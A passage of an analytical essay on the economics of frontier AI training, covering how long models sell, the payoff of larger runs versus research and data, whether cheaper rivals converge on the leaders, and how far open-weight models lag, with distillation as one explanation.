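GPT-4.5 may be an example. It had a lower loss than earlier OpenAI models, but according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI believes that OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model, and saw this as a disaster. This is an outsider's guess, but it fits with OpenAI probably having trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI explains that change by the better returns OpenAI could get from post-training at the time.

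### How long the model sells

A lab has to recover the cost of a training run before a better model takes its customers. GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model for only four months, from August to December 2025. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimate in *Can AI companies become profitable?* that OpenAI took in $6 billion over those months and spent $4 billion on inference, leaving a gross profit of about $2 billion. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch, so they conclude that GPT-5 probably did not recover its costs.

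This is good evidence that models have short lives, but it doesn't show that training GPT-5 was a mistake. The $2 billion is the gross profit on all OpenAI's products, including sales to people who would have kept paying for the older models. The $5 billion covers all research, much of which will help later models. Suppose the final run cost $0.5 billion and OpenAI would have made $1.2 billion in gross profit without it. The run would then have made the company $0.3 billion better off, even though the four months look like a heavy loss.

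How long a model sells has a large effect on the best size for its training run. Suppose the 6 × C^s in the example is what a model earns each year, at a steady rate.

| Months on sale | Value of s above which $10 billion beats $1 billion | Best size of run if s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.74 | $1 billion |
| 6 | 0.60 | $2.3 billion |
| 12 | 0.40 | $9 billion |
| 24 | 0.24 | $36 billion |

When s is 0.5, halving the selling life cuts the best size to a quarter of what it was. With a selling life as short as GPT-5's, the $10 billion run would need an elasticity well above what the trials support.

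Anthropic's revenue in 2026 also suggests that models have short commercial lives. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports, from the company's filing for a share offering, that more than 80 per cent of its revenue comes from models no more than six months old. This shows how fast customers move to new models, but not how much more they spend when they do. The share would be just as high if every customer switched on launch day and paid the same as before, even though the new model would have added no revenue.

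### Counting the gain, and allowing for failure

Probably the easiest mistake to make in this calculation is to confuse a model's total earnings with the gain it brings. Suppose the lab in the example would earn another $4 billion from its current model over the same period if it trained nothing new. At s = 0.3, the $10 billion run earns $12 billion and appears to make a profit of $2 billion. But $4 billion of those earnings would have come in anyway, so the run leaves the lab $2 billion worse off. The $1 billion run gains $1 billion instead of the apparent $5 billion. The old model's earnings affect whether either run is worth doing, but not which is better, since the same amount is subtracted from both.

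Those earnings are hard to estimate because rivals keep improving. Anthropic's revenue rose 45 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow by its standards. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's models had for a time compared poorly with those of OpenAI and other labs. If a lab that doesn't improve its models soon loses its customers, its old model will earn little in future and the gain from a new one is large. All labs can be in this position at once, and each then has good reason to train a bigger model even if the industry as a whole earns little more as a result.

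A run may also fail outright, because training becomes unstable or the finished model is not worth releasing. In the favourable case, where s is 0.5, the $10 billion run nets $9 billion if it succeeds. If it has a 21 per cent chance of producing nothing the lab can sell, its expected payoff drops to about $5 billion, no better than that of a $1 billion run certain to succeed.

Ladders also help here, because the lab can compare the loss during training with the forecast and stop early if something is wrong. With a 20 per cent chance of failure, the large run has an expected payoff of $5.2 billion if the lab discovers the problem only at the end, and $6.7 billion if it discovers it a quarter of the way through and uses the chips for something else.

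### A small chance of a very large prize

So far the example includes only ordinary sales, but many people at the labs have a much larger payoff in mind. Sevilla and colleagues note that a company whose AI could outcompete humans at nearly all valuable work might capture trillions of dollars, far more than any plausible development cost. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as describing a bet of this kind. On his reading, the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI research, and it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.

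Suppose the $10 billion run has a 1 per cent better chance of winning such a prize than the $1 billion run. On ordinary sales, with the three values of s equally likely, the large run is worse by $5 billion − $2.83 billion, or $2.17 billion. The extra chance makes up for this if

0.01 × prize > $2.17 billion

so the prize must exceed about $217 billion. That is small compared with the value of automating even a modest part of the world's work, and so the argument is tempting. Its weakness lies in the 1 per cent. At 0.1 per cent the prize would have to exceed $2.2 trillion, and hardly anyone can say which of the two probabilities is closer to the truth.

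The figure also has to be the extra chance of winning that the larger run adds. If the lab would win the prize a year later anyway, the larger run only brings it forward. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, getting the prize a year earlier is worth about 9 per cent of its value, so the prize would have to exceed $2.4 trillion to justify the larger run. If a rival would otherwise win, the lab's whole prize is at stake, although society might gain little from the lab winning instead.

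This reasoning would justify any spending if used carelessly, because one can always imagine a prize large enough to make up for a high cost and a low probability. Decision theorists call this problem fanaticism. A sensible precaution is to settle on the size of the prize and the extra chance of winning it before looking at the cost, and then see how the expected payoff changes as the run grows. The table assumes that each tenfold increase in spending adds one percentage point to the chance of winning.

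| Increase in the cost of the run | Average loss on ordinary sales | Prize needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion to $10 billion | $2.2 billion | $217 billion |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | $72 billion | $7.2 trillion |
| $100 billion to $1 trillion | $850 billion | $85 trillion |

A lab that values the prize at $1 trillion should take the first step but not the second. The argument therefore limits how much a lab should spend, as long as the prize is finite and each step adds no more to the chance of winning than the one before. Someone who finds the argument equally convincing at every row has probably been adjusting their estimate of the prize to fit the cost.

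The argument is strongest when there is evidence that the larger run is more likely to win. Suppose a lab used a ladder to forecast that a $10 billion run would reach the loss at which OpenAI expects transformative capabilities, and that a $1 billion run would not. The lab would then have some evidence, though it would still have to judge whether OpenAI's expectation is right.

The lab must also be able to afford the loss, since in 99 cases out of 100 the extra chance brings nothing. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's account, so a $10 billion loss would take less than 8 per cent of it. For a company with only $12 billion, the same loss could end its chances of winning with a later model. Failure can also hurt the whole industry. Bengio and colleagues warn that companies may sharply cut their spending on scale if the investments don't bring in revenue.

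The calculation should also include small chances of very large losses. If the larger run also raises the risk of a disaster by one percentage point, a disaster that does $217 billion of damage cancels the expected gain from a prize of the same size. Much of that damage would fall on people outside the company, so a lab that counts only its own profits will give it too little weight. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger quite a lot in its filing, partly because it wants to sound as normal as possible to investors.

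## Dividing a compute budget between larger runs, research and data

A lab that turns down a $10 billion training run can spend the money on experiments to find better training methods, on better training text, or on chips to serve customers. The usual economic rule is to move money between uses until the last dollar in each brings the same gain. Past success is therefore a poor guide on its own. Experiments may have produced most of a lab's progress so far, but if researchers have already found the easy improvements, more money may be better spent elsewhere.

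### A larger run or a better method

With the Chinchilla exponent of 0.154, a run ten times larger cuts the reducible loss by about 30 per cent (10^−0.154 = 0.70), but only for one model. A discovery that makes training three times as efficient cuts it by about 16 per cent (3^−0.154 = 0.84) and also improves later models.

Suppose a lab's current run costs $1 billion. Making the run ten times larger costs another $9 billion, an average of about $300 million for each percentage point of reducible loss removed, but the cost per point rises quickly as the run grows. Tripling the run costs $2 billion and removes 16 points, at about $130 million each. Going from three times to ten times the original size costs another $7 billion and removes only 14 more points, at about $490 million each. So a $2 billion research project that triples efficiency is no better than tripling the run if it helps only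 one model, but it is a much better use of money than the last $7 billion of the tenfold run.

The discovery's value also depends on how long it stays exclusive. Suppose a lower loss earns extra money only while rivals can't match it, the lab sells each model for six months, and no rival can afford an equally large run in that time. The table shows the most the lab could pay for the threefold gain and still earn more per dollar than from a larger run.

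| Months before rivals use the method | Highest cost that beats tripling the run | Highest cost that beats a tenfold run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1 billion | $2.3 billion |
| 6 | $2 billion | $4.7 billion |
| 12 | $4 billion | $9.4 billion |
| 24 | $8 billion | $18.8 billion |

A lab that discovers a better method probably keeps its advantage for at least about three months. Epoch AI points out that even a company that instantly understood a rival's new method would need to train a model with it, which might take three months. The company would also have to work out which of the rival's ideas mattered. After a leak, the lab that made the discovery still trains its models more cheaply than before, but so do its rivals, and competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers.

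Leaks also give weaker labs a reason to copy instead of experimenting. If they do, final training runs should take a larger share of their research and development (R&D) compute. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern in the Chinese companies' accounts. MiniMax's share was 23 per cent, which fits, and Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Z.ai's share was 12 per cent, which is close to OpenAI's and doesn't fit. Excluding the final runs for its video models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12 per cent, but that figure is too low because the total still includes research on video. Three companies are too few to show whether weaker labs follow the pattern.

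### What labs' budgets imply

The rule has a simple form when research and scale both act through effective compute. If C is spending on the final run and R is spending on research, suppose that

effective compute ∝ C × R^ρ

where ρ is the percentage rise in efficiency for a 1 per cent rise in research spending. The best division of a fixed budget is then R/C = ρ. The scaling exponent does not appear in the answer. It determines how much extra effective compute is worth, but not the cheapest way to get it.

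*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the same relation in reverse, inferring how strongly results respond to each input from the share of its budget a lab spends on that input. This assumes the lab divides its money well. If it doesn't, the shares still indicate how strongly the lab believes results respond to each input.

OpenAI put about 90 per cent of its 2024 R&D compute into work other than final runs, which would imply an implausibly high ρ of 9. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that ρ is about 1 in the long run, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. A ρ of 1 would mean splitting compute equally between final runs and other work.

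The gap probably reflects how the accounts are drawn up more than the returns to research. The 90 per cent covers more than the search for better methods, and some of the work prepares for later and larger runs. A lab also has reasons to keep its final run smaller than it could afford, since a larger model costs more to serve and a longer run delays the launch.

Newer figures mostly cover the broader split between R&D and serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, after putting a larger share into R&D in 2024. Its total capacity more than quadrupled over the year, to the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. R&D therefore had at least twice as much compute at the end of 2025 as a year earlier, even though its share fell.

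Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, so R&D took about 60 per cent of the total. A training run of 10^26 FLOP, more than most of the 2026 Claude models took, would cost only about 5 per cent of that R&D figure at the prices used earlier. So Anthropic, too, probably uses most of its R&D compute for something other than final runs. Cunningham and colleagues list the division of R&D spending among the most useful numbers labs could publish.

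### Smaller models trained for longer

The survey *Foundations of GenIR* (2025) notes that the best model size is much smaller when inference compute is counted along with training compute. This table uses the 2024 refit of the Chinchilla formula to show the trade-off between model size and training data for three models that reach the same loss.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute |
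|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1 |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | about 100 | 1.3 |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | about 1,700 | 5.2 |

Halving the model's size while keeping the same loss takes 30 per cent more training compute and halves the compute needed for each token the model processes. If running a model takes two operations per parameter per token, the lab recovers the extra training compute after the model has processed about 2.5 trillion tokens. Halving the size again saves compute overall only after about another 66 trillion tokens. Under this formula, no amount of training text would let a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters reach the same loss.

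*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports that developers train frontier models on up to 100 times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends, to save inference compute both when serving customers and during RL. The 17.5-billion-parameter model in the table gets about 84 times the recommended amount. Such a model would look like a poor use of compute if it were judged by pretraining loss alone.

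### Better data or better models

Research money can go into the training text or into the model and how it learns. Patel and Han tried to measure which had contributed more. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a state-of-the-art published model recipe and a state-of-the-art public text collection, then trained different combinations of recipe and text with up to 10^19 FLOP. Losses on different texts are not comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

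At 10^19 FLOP, six years of improvements in data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and improvements in models over the same period made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were largely independent, since adding a data effect to a model effect explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores. GPT-2's training text came from about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, creators of public datasets drew on the whole web and used trained classifiers to choose pages that made models better.

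On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain. That doesn't mean a lab should put two-thirds of its research budget into data, because the experiment measured what the improvements achieved, not what they cost or what the next one would bring. A lab can filter a fixed supply of text only a limited number of times, and Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic text can extend that supply.

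The small scale is also a serious limit. A run of 10^19 FLOP is a ten-millionth the size of a 10^26 run and costs about $20 at the prices used earlier. Patel and Han expect good filtering to matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so the lab has to train on the same pages many times, which gives worse results than training on a larger, less polished collection.

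Their method probably undervalues model design for a different reason. Much of the work on design has made large runs possible, by keeping training stable and fitting models into the memory of many chips. An improvement that prevents a $500 million run from failing may show no gain in a $20 test.

The two gains multiply to 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. That is well below the threefold a year that Epoch AI estimated for larger models. Different tests could explain some of the gap, and better methods may also help large runs more than small ones.

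### Whether better methods change the exponent

Toby Ord takes the opposite view in the essay on Forethought's website. He holds that better methods lower the constant in the scaling law but do not change the exponent.

The main early study of the question, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) by Anson Ho and colleagues, supports this. It fitted several statistical models to data on past language models. A statistical model in which progress came only from changes in the exponents predicted held-out results about as badly as one with no progress. When both kinds of progress were allowed, changes in the exponents contributed very little.

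Even if Ord is right, a constant that keeps falling is worth a lot of money. In *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, Lu (2026) treats the exponent as fixed and asks how fast efficiency must improve to keep progress affordable. With an exponent of 0.154, halving the reducible loss takes about 6.5 doublings of effective compute. On a constant budget per run, that would take nearly nine years if efficiency doubled every 16 months, the rate Lu cites for image recognition in the 2010s. If efficiency tripled every year, it would take about four years.

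Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, challenge the assumption that a method is worth the same at every scale. They started from the estimate by Ho and colleagues that efficiency had improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find out where the gain came from. In a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, they switched off individual improvements and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most were worth less than a factor of two. Even all the tested changes together, including the move to transformers from an older design called the LSTM, gave only 7.9-fold. (Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold, so adding up the results of single experiments exaggerates what a lab will get.)

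When Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at several sizes, they found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach a fairly high loss, but 29 times to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the compute of typical 2023 models, with the model sizes that Kaplan's group had recommended, they estimated a 352-fold gap. Correcting those sizes as the Chinchilla paper advised gave a further 3.7-fold gain, which also grows with scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold gain that they could account for.

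The 352-fold figure is fragile. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and extrapolating that far turns a small error in either exponent into a very large one in the result. Gundlach and colleagues got an exponent of 0.093 for their transformers, against Chinchilla's 0.154, using a different tokenizer and different text. At 0.093, a tenfold larger run would cut the reducible loss by only 19 per cent, and a threefold efficiency gain would cut it by 10 per cent. Still, a gap that widens within the measured range is better evidence than the earlier statistical fits. Compute and publication dates rose together in the historical data, so in those fits a method that improves with scale could easily look like steady progress over time.

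In these experiments, a modern transformer and one with 2017-style components had almost the same exponent, so Ord's description fits most of the improvements since 2017, but not the invention of the transformer itself. A lab can therefore fund two rather different kinds of research: steady refinement, which brings modest and fairly predictable gains, and the search for rare new designs, whose value may appear only at large scale.

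### When research and scale need each other

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method whose benefit grows with scale. Mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each token, might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If the gain rose smoothly in between, the method would raise the exponent from 0.154 to about 0.171.

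In that case research and scale are complements, so more of one makes the other worth more. This has only a small direct effect on the budget. If ρ is 1, research's best share falls from 50 to about 47 per cent, because each dollar spent on the final run now buys slightly more. The effect on the cost of experiments is much larger. A test at 10^20 FLOP costs a few hundred dollars and would show a gain of 10 per cent, which a busy team might ignore. A test at 10^25 FLOP costs over $20 million and would show the fourfold gain. Some methods may even make small models worse. A lab that wants to find methods whose gains grow with scale has to pay for large experiments, which may be another reason why so little of OpenAI's compute went to final runs.

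Leaks matter less for methods whose benefits grow with compute. A rival that trains at 10^20 FLOP gains 10 per cent from the same discovery, and only a rival with a comparable compute budget gets the full benefit. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that past algorithmic progress has favoured the companies with the most compute.

### Hooker's case for moving away from scale

The computer scientist Sara Hooker thinks the industry relies too heavily on size. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) asked whether bigger is always better. The later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing fast. For example, Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5 per cent of the parameters. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, a commentary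 on the essay, reports that Hooker found the same trend across two years of entries on a public leaderboard.

Because the smaller models were also newer, these comparisons show that methods improved a great deal from one model to the next, but not that size stopped helping. Parameter count is also a poor measure of compute now that labs train small models on so much text.

Hooker's point about prediction is stronger. Mozilla Ventures' *Everything Intelligent Adapts* quotes Hooker as saying that talk of abilities appearing from nowhere amounts to admitting that "our scaling laws don't actually equip us to know what is coming". Loss is only weakly linked to individual skills, which supports this.

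Mozilla Ventures adds that the leading labs are probably under-investing in other directions, such as synthetic data and new ways of training, which it says can improve performance 5- to 20-fold for a fraction of the compute. If that were true, every lab following the allocation rule would pursue these gains before enlarging a run. But OpenAI already used about nine-tenths of its R&D compute outside final runs, so the criticism applies better to the industry's total spending on chips than to how labs divide their compute. Hooker and Mozilla Ventures also have money at stake. Fortune (2026) reported that Hooker's company, Adaption Labs, had raised $50 million to build models that learn continuously without expensive retraining, and Mozilla Ventures is one of the investors.

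### AI systems as researchers

Research would bring a further return if the models it improved then did some of the research. OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of the company's research compute used to run coding models for its own staff grew 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1 per cent or less. OpenAI adds that such figures measure adoption and don't by themselves show research progress.

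Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would be strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in staff or compute. In their model, the condition is

return to research × research gain per unit of capability × capability gain from efficiency > 1

The return to research is ρ in the long run, about 1. They measure capability on Epoch AI's index, the ECI. Past models gained about 6.5 points each time the logarithm of compute rose by one, or about 15 points for a tenfold increase, and they assume that better efficiency has the same effect as more compute. The condition then requires each extra ECI point to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. (The similarity to the Chinchilla exponent is a coincidence.)

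Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point in a model's score actually speeds up engineering by about 9 per cent. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in early 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold speed-up, which is about 9 per cent a point, compounded over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, but they also expect the effect of each point to grow as models improve.

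Feedback below the threshold can still be valuable. Suppose the 9 per cent figure is right and stays constant, and a lab permanently triples its research effort. Efficiency eventually triples, which adds about 7 ECI points. Those points raise research productivity about 1.9-fold, which leads to a further 1.9-fold gain in efficiency, then a 1.4-fold gain, then smaller ones. In total, efficiency improves about 12-fold. But a larger training run also produces a more capable model, and the same feedback multiplies its benefit equally. In this model, AI-run research is therefore a reason to spend more on both research and larger runs, but it doesn't change the best split between them.

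The calculation depends on whether research works as well when compute stops growing. Gundlach and colleagues found that efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If research effort still triples each year, slower progress means a lower return to research and a higher threshold.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
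|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 1.5 times | 0.37 | 42% |

A large lab with a fixed supply of chips would probably fall between the frontier and small-scale figures, since its runs would stay large but stop growing.

Davidson agrees that methods that improve with scale make the return to research look too high, but thinks the error is small if labs measure progress over short intervals. In another invented example, a lab trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the lab records an efficiency gain of about 3.3-fold. If it tests the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale, the gain is only 2.5-fold, which is what research would have achieved on fixed compute.

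That difference matters more the closer a lab is to the threshold. If research inputs tripled over the year, the return to research would be 1.10 on the first measure and 0.83 on the second. In the model Davidson uses, once AI has automated the research, a value above 1 leads to runaway progress and a value below 1 leads to a gradual slowdown. The two values fall on either side of 1, but they come from invented numbers, so they aren't evidence of which side real labs are on. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the measurements needed to find out.

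Cunningham and colleagues point out that growing budgets may have produced the historical pattern. Labs that expected ever larger runs had more reason to look for methods that work best at large scale than for methods that make the most of a fixed amount of compute. A lab that could no longer buy more chips, or an AI system tasked with improving itself on the chips it had, would look for the latter, as university groups with small budgets already do to some extent.

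## How long a lead in compute keeps its value against cheaper rivals

A lab that outspends its rivals on training gets a better model, but the rivals also get better methods and cheaper chips every year. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that diminishing returns will therefore remove most of the advantage, and that in the long run even a developer with a small fixed budget (a "meek" one) will have models nearly as good as the leader's.

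### The meek-models argument

Gundlach and colleagues compare two developers who start with $1,000 each, enough for about 10^20 FLOP. Loss follows a version of the Chinchilla law:

L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

Each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as many FLOP, and better algorithms make each FLOP 2.8 times as effective. Both developers get these gains, so each one's effective compute grows about 3.9-fold a year. The leader also raises its spending 3.57-fold a year, which brings its total growth to 14-fold. The table shows the results.

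| Years from the start | Leader's budget | Follower's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 2 | $13,000 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 6 | $2.1 million | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The leader pulls away at first because it moves along the curve faster. But it soon has little reducible loss left to remove, while the follower keeps removing 19 per cent of its remaining reducible loss each year. After ten years the leader spends 340,000 times as much as the follower, but the gap between them is less than half its peak.

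With these numbers, the peak comes after about 3.3 years. With an exponent close to the one Kaplan's group found in 2020, it would come after nine or ten years. A developer who had kept to GPT-2's 2019 training budget of roughly $25,000 to $50,000 would have been at the greatest disadvantage in the early or mid-2020s.

The gap in loss also narrows if the follower's budget grows as fast as the leader's. Suppose the exponent is 0.154 and the leader always has 100 times the follower's compute. The leader's reducible loss is then about half the follower's (100^−0.154 = 0.49), say 0.20 against 0.40. If both gain a thousandfold in effective compute, both losses shrink to 35 per cent of what they were, or about 0.07 and 0.14. The gap falls from 0.20 to 0.07, although the leader still has 100 times the compute and half the loss.

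Measured in time, however, the follower has not caught up at all. It still needs a hundredfold gain to reach the leader's present loss, which takes 3.4 years at 3.9-fold a year. The fixed-budget follower in the table falls further behind in time even as its loss gets closer to the leader's. After ten years, it has only reached the loss that the leader had after about five.

The evidence for convergence is weaker than the theoretical case for it. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best score on MMLU-Pro with the best score among models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, and found that the gap had narrowed substantially. But MMLU-Pro scores have a ceiling, which can narrow the gap as the top models approach it, and a low-priced model may come from a well-funded lab. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what customers can buy on a fixed budget than of what developers can build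 on one. When Gundlach and colleagues used parameter counts as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or even growing, though they call that result inconclusive.

### Which measures of capability converge

One way to judge a gap of 0.07 is to ask how much text an ideal observer, who can see the probabilities both models assign, would need to tell with 95 per cent confidence which predicts better. A formula in the same paper gives the answer as 2.65 divided by the gap, which is 13 tokens for a gap of 0.20 and 38 tokens for 0.07. Gundlach and colleagues take this increase as a sign of convergence, but 38 tokens is only a sentence or two, so an ideal observer could still easily tell the models apart.

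All three also worked on a successor paper, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), in which the conclusion depends on what one measures. The paper calls a measure "meek" if the gap between two developers shrinks to zero even when one's compute grows exponentially faster than the other's, and "mighty" if it doesn't. Any measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers end up close to the limit.

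On a measure with no upper limit, the gap between a developer with a lead in compute and its rivals almost never closes. Suppose two developers' compute grows each year by different factors, a and b. After t years it has grown by a^t and b^t. The logarithms of these are t × log a and t × log b, which keep moving apart. Taking the logarithm again leaves a constant difference. So, for measures that grow smoothly, the gap closes only if the measure rises more slowly than log(log C), where C is compute, and few things that people value rise so slowly.

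The hundredfold example shows how much the choice matters. Fogelson and colleagues argue that a model's error rate is roughly proportional to its reducible loss. Suppose the follower gets 0.4 per cent of the steps in a task wrong and the leader 0.2 per cent, that errors are independent, and that neither model can correct its mistakes.

| Measure | Follower and leader at first | After both gain a thousandfold | Gap |
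|---|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss | 0.40 and 0.20 | 0.14 and 0.07 | Narrows |
| Steps done correctly | 99.6% and 99.8% | 99.86% and 99.93% | Narrows |
| "Nines" of reliability, log10(1/error rate) | 2.4 and 2.7 | 2.9 and 3.2 | Stays at 0.3 |
| Steps completed with 50% success | 173 and 346 | 502 and 1,004 | Widens |

Every row describes the same two models. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use them. One checks the code every few hours and wants it to be right each time, so the cheaper model soon serves almost as well. The other wants to delegate the longest possible task and will always get more from the leading model. Similarly, chess engines may go on getting stronger for many orders of magnitude of compute, but an engine on a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so anyone who only wants to beat people has no use for a better engine.

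Their paper includes stylised curves, which they stress are not forecasts, for a follower whose spending stays where the leader's was when GPT-4 came out. With their constants, the leader's advantage on four-hour tasks falls from about 41 percentage points at the end of 2026 to 3 points in 2035. Over the same years, the leader's time horizon grows from about 8 times the follower's to more than 500 times.

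Both papers assume that the follower gets every improvement in algorithms as soon as the leader does. Secrecy would slow the follower down, though Fogelson and colleagues point out that bounded measures still converge eventually unless sharing stops altogether. RL is a harder problem for the theory, as the 2025 paper acknowledges. The argument for convergence depends on all models learning to predict the same human text, and a lab that trains on tasks it creates itself may teach its models things the text doesn't contain.

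### How far behind the followers are

Real followers do much better than these fixed-budget ones. Most of the evidence concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and which come mainly from Chinese labs. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each model's lag by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, matched the score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

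Epoch AI has measured how far open-weight models lag on its own index, the ECI, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) has estimated the lag from METR's time horizons. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates it for hacking skills, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the lag on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

| What the test measures | Lag of the best open-weight models | Source |
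|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| General ability (ECI), January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points, on average | Epoch AI |
| Time horizon, September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Hacking skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Furniture assembly, September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |

The lag is probably longer in practice than on the general indexes. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post that compared models on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests whose questions are secret, possibly because developers can build practice tasks that resemble a public test. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found that the open-weight Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks, yet they still preferred Fable for their daily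 work, partly because Anthropic had built better products around it. Raschka notes that the leading labs may also have reached any given score months earlier with models they kept private.

It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a leading lab opens a new era, such as reasoning models or agents, and the others work out what it did. They report that open models have caught up in half the time in each successive era. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, then 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2. Both later times are shorter than the first, but by somewhat less than half, and the trend covers only three eras.

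Single releases also change the measured lag considerably. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks the lag, puts it at its widest, nearly 10 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. The LessWrong post puts it at its narrowest a month later, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1.

### What copying and distillation explain

A lag of three or four months is surprisingly short for labs with so little compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If effective compute at the frontier grows twelvefold a year, as Epoch AI's older figures imply, a tenfold disadvantage should put a follower about 11 months behind. A lag of three to four months corresponds to only about a twofold disadvantage, so the followers seem to make up a factor of four or five in some other way. On the secret tests, where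 they lag by 8 to 10 months, they make up less than a factor of two.

Cheaper rivals probably don't keep up by inventing better methods, because experiments need compute too and the leaders can pay more for researchers. Copying lets a follower skip the leader's failed experiments, but it takes time. A small academic team needed about seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. The leaders can also copy their rivals, especially those that publish their models.

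Distillation, or training on the outputs of a stronger model, helps followers more clearly. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 scored 72.6 per cent on the AIME, against 79.8 for R1. A model with 7 billion parameters trained the same way scored only 55.5. About 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough for this training, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI guesses from such patchy evidence that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. That reduction is about as large as the factor to be explained on the general indexes.

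The match may be partly luck, and some developers think distillation matters less than this. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post from inside the AI company Zyphra, which distils models itself, argues that the borrowed data mostly gives a model a starting point for RL, and that the large gains in ability come from RL. On this view, labs distil mainly because it is much cheaper than paying human experts to write examples. A ban would then raise a follower's costs without setting it back much. It would also be hard to enforce because, as Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, open models now serve as teachers themselves.

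Distillation seems to be widespread. OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a large scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*), and The Information's *OpenAI's Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China's AI Labs* reported similar efforts aimed at GPT-6 Astra. Such accusations show that labs distil, but not how much they gain by it.

### Racing for first place

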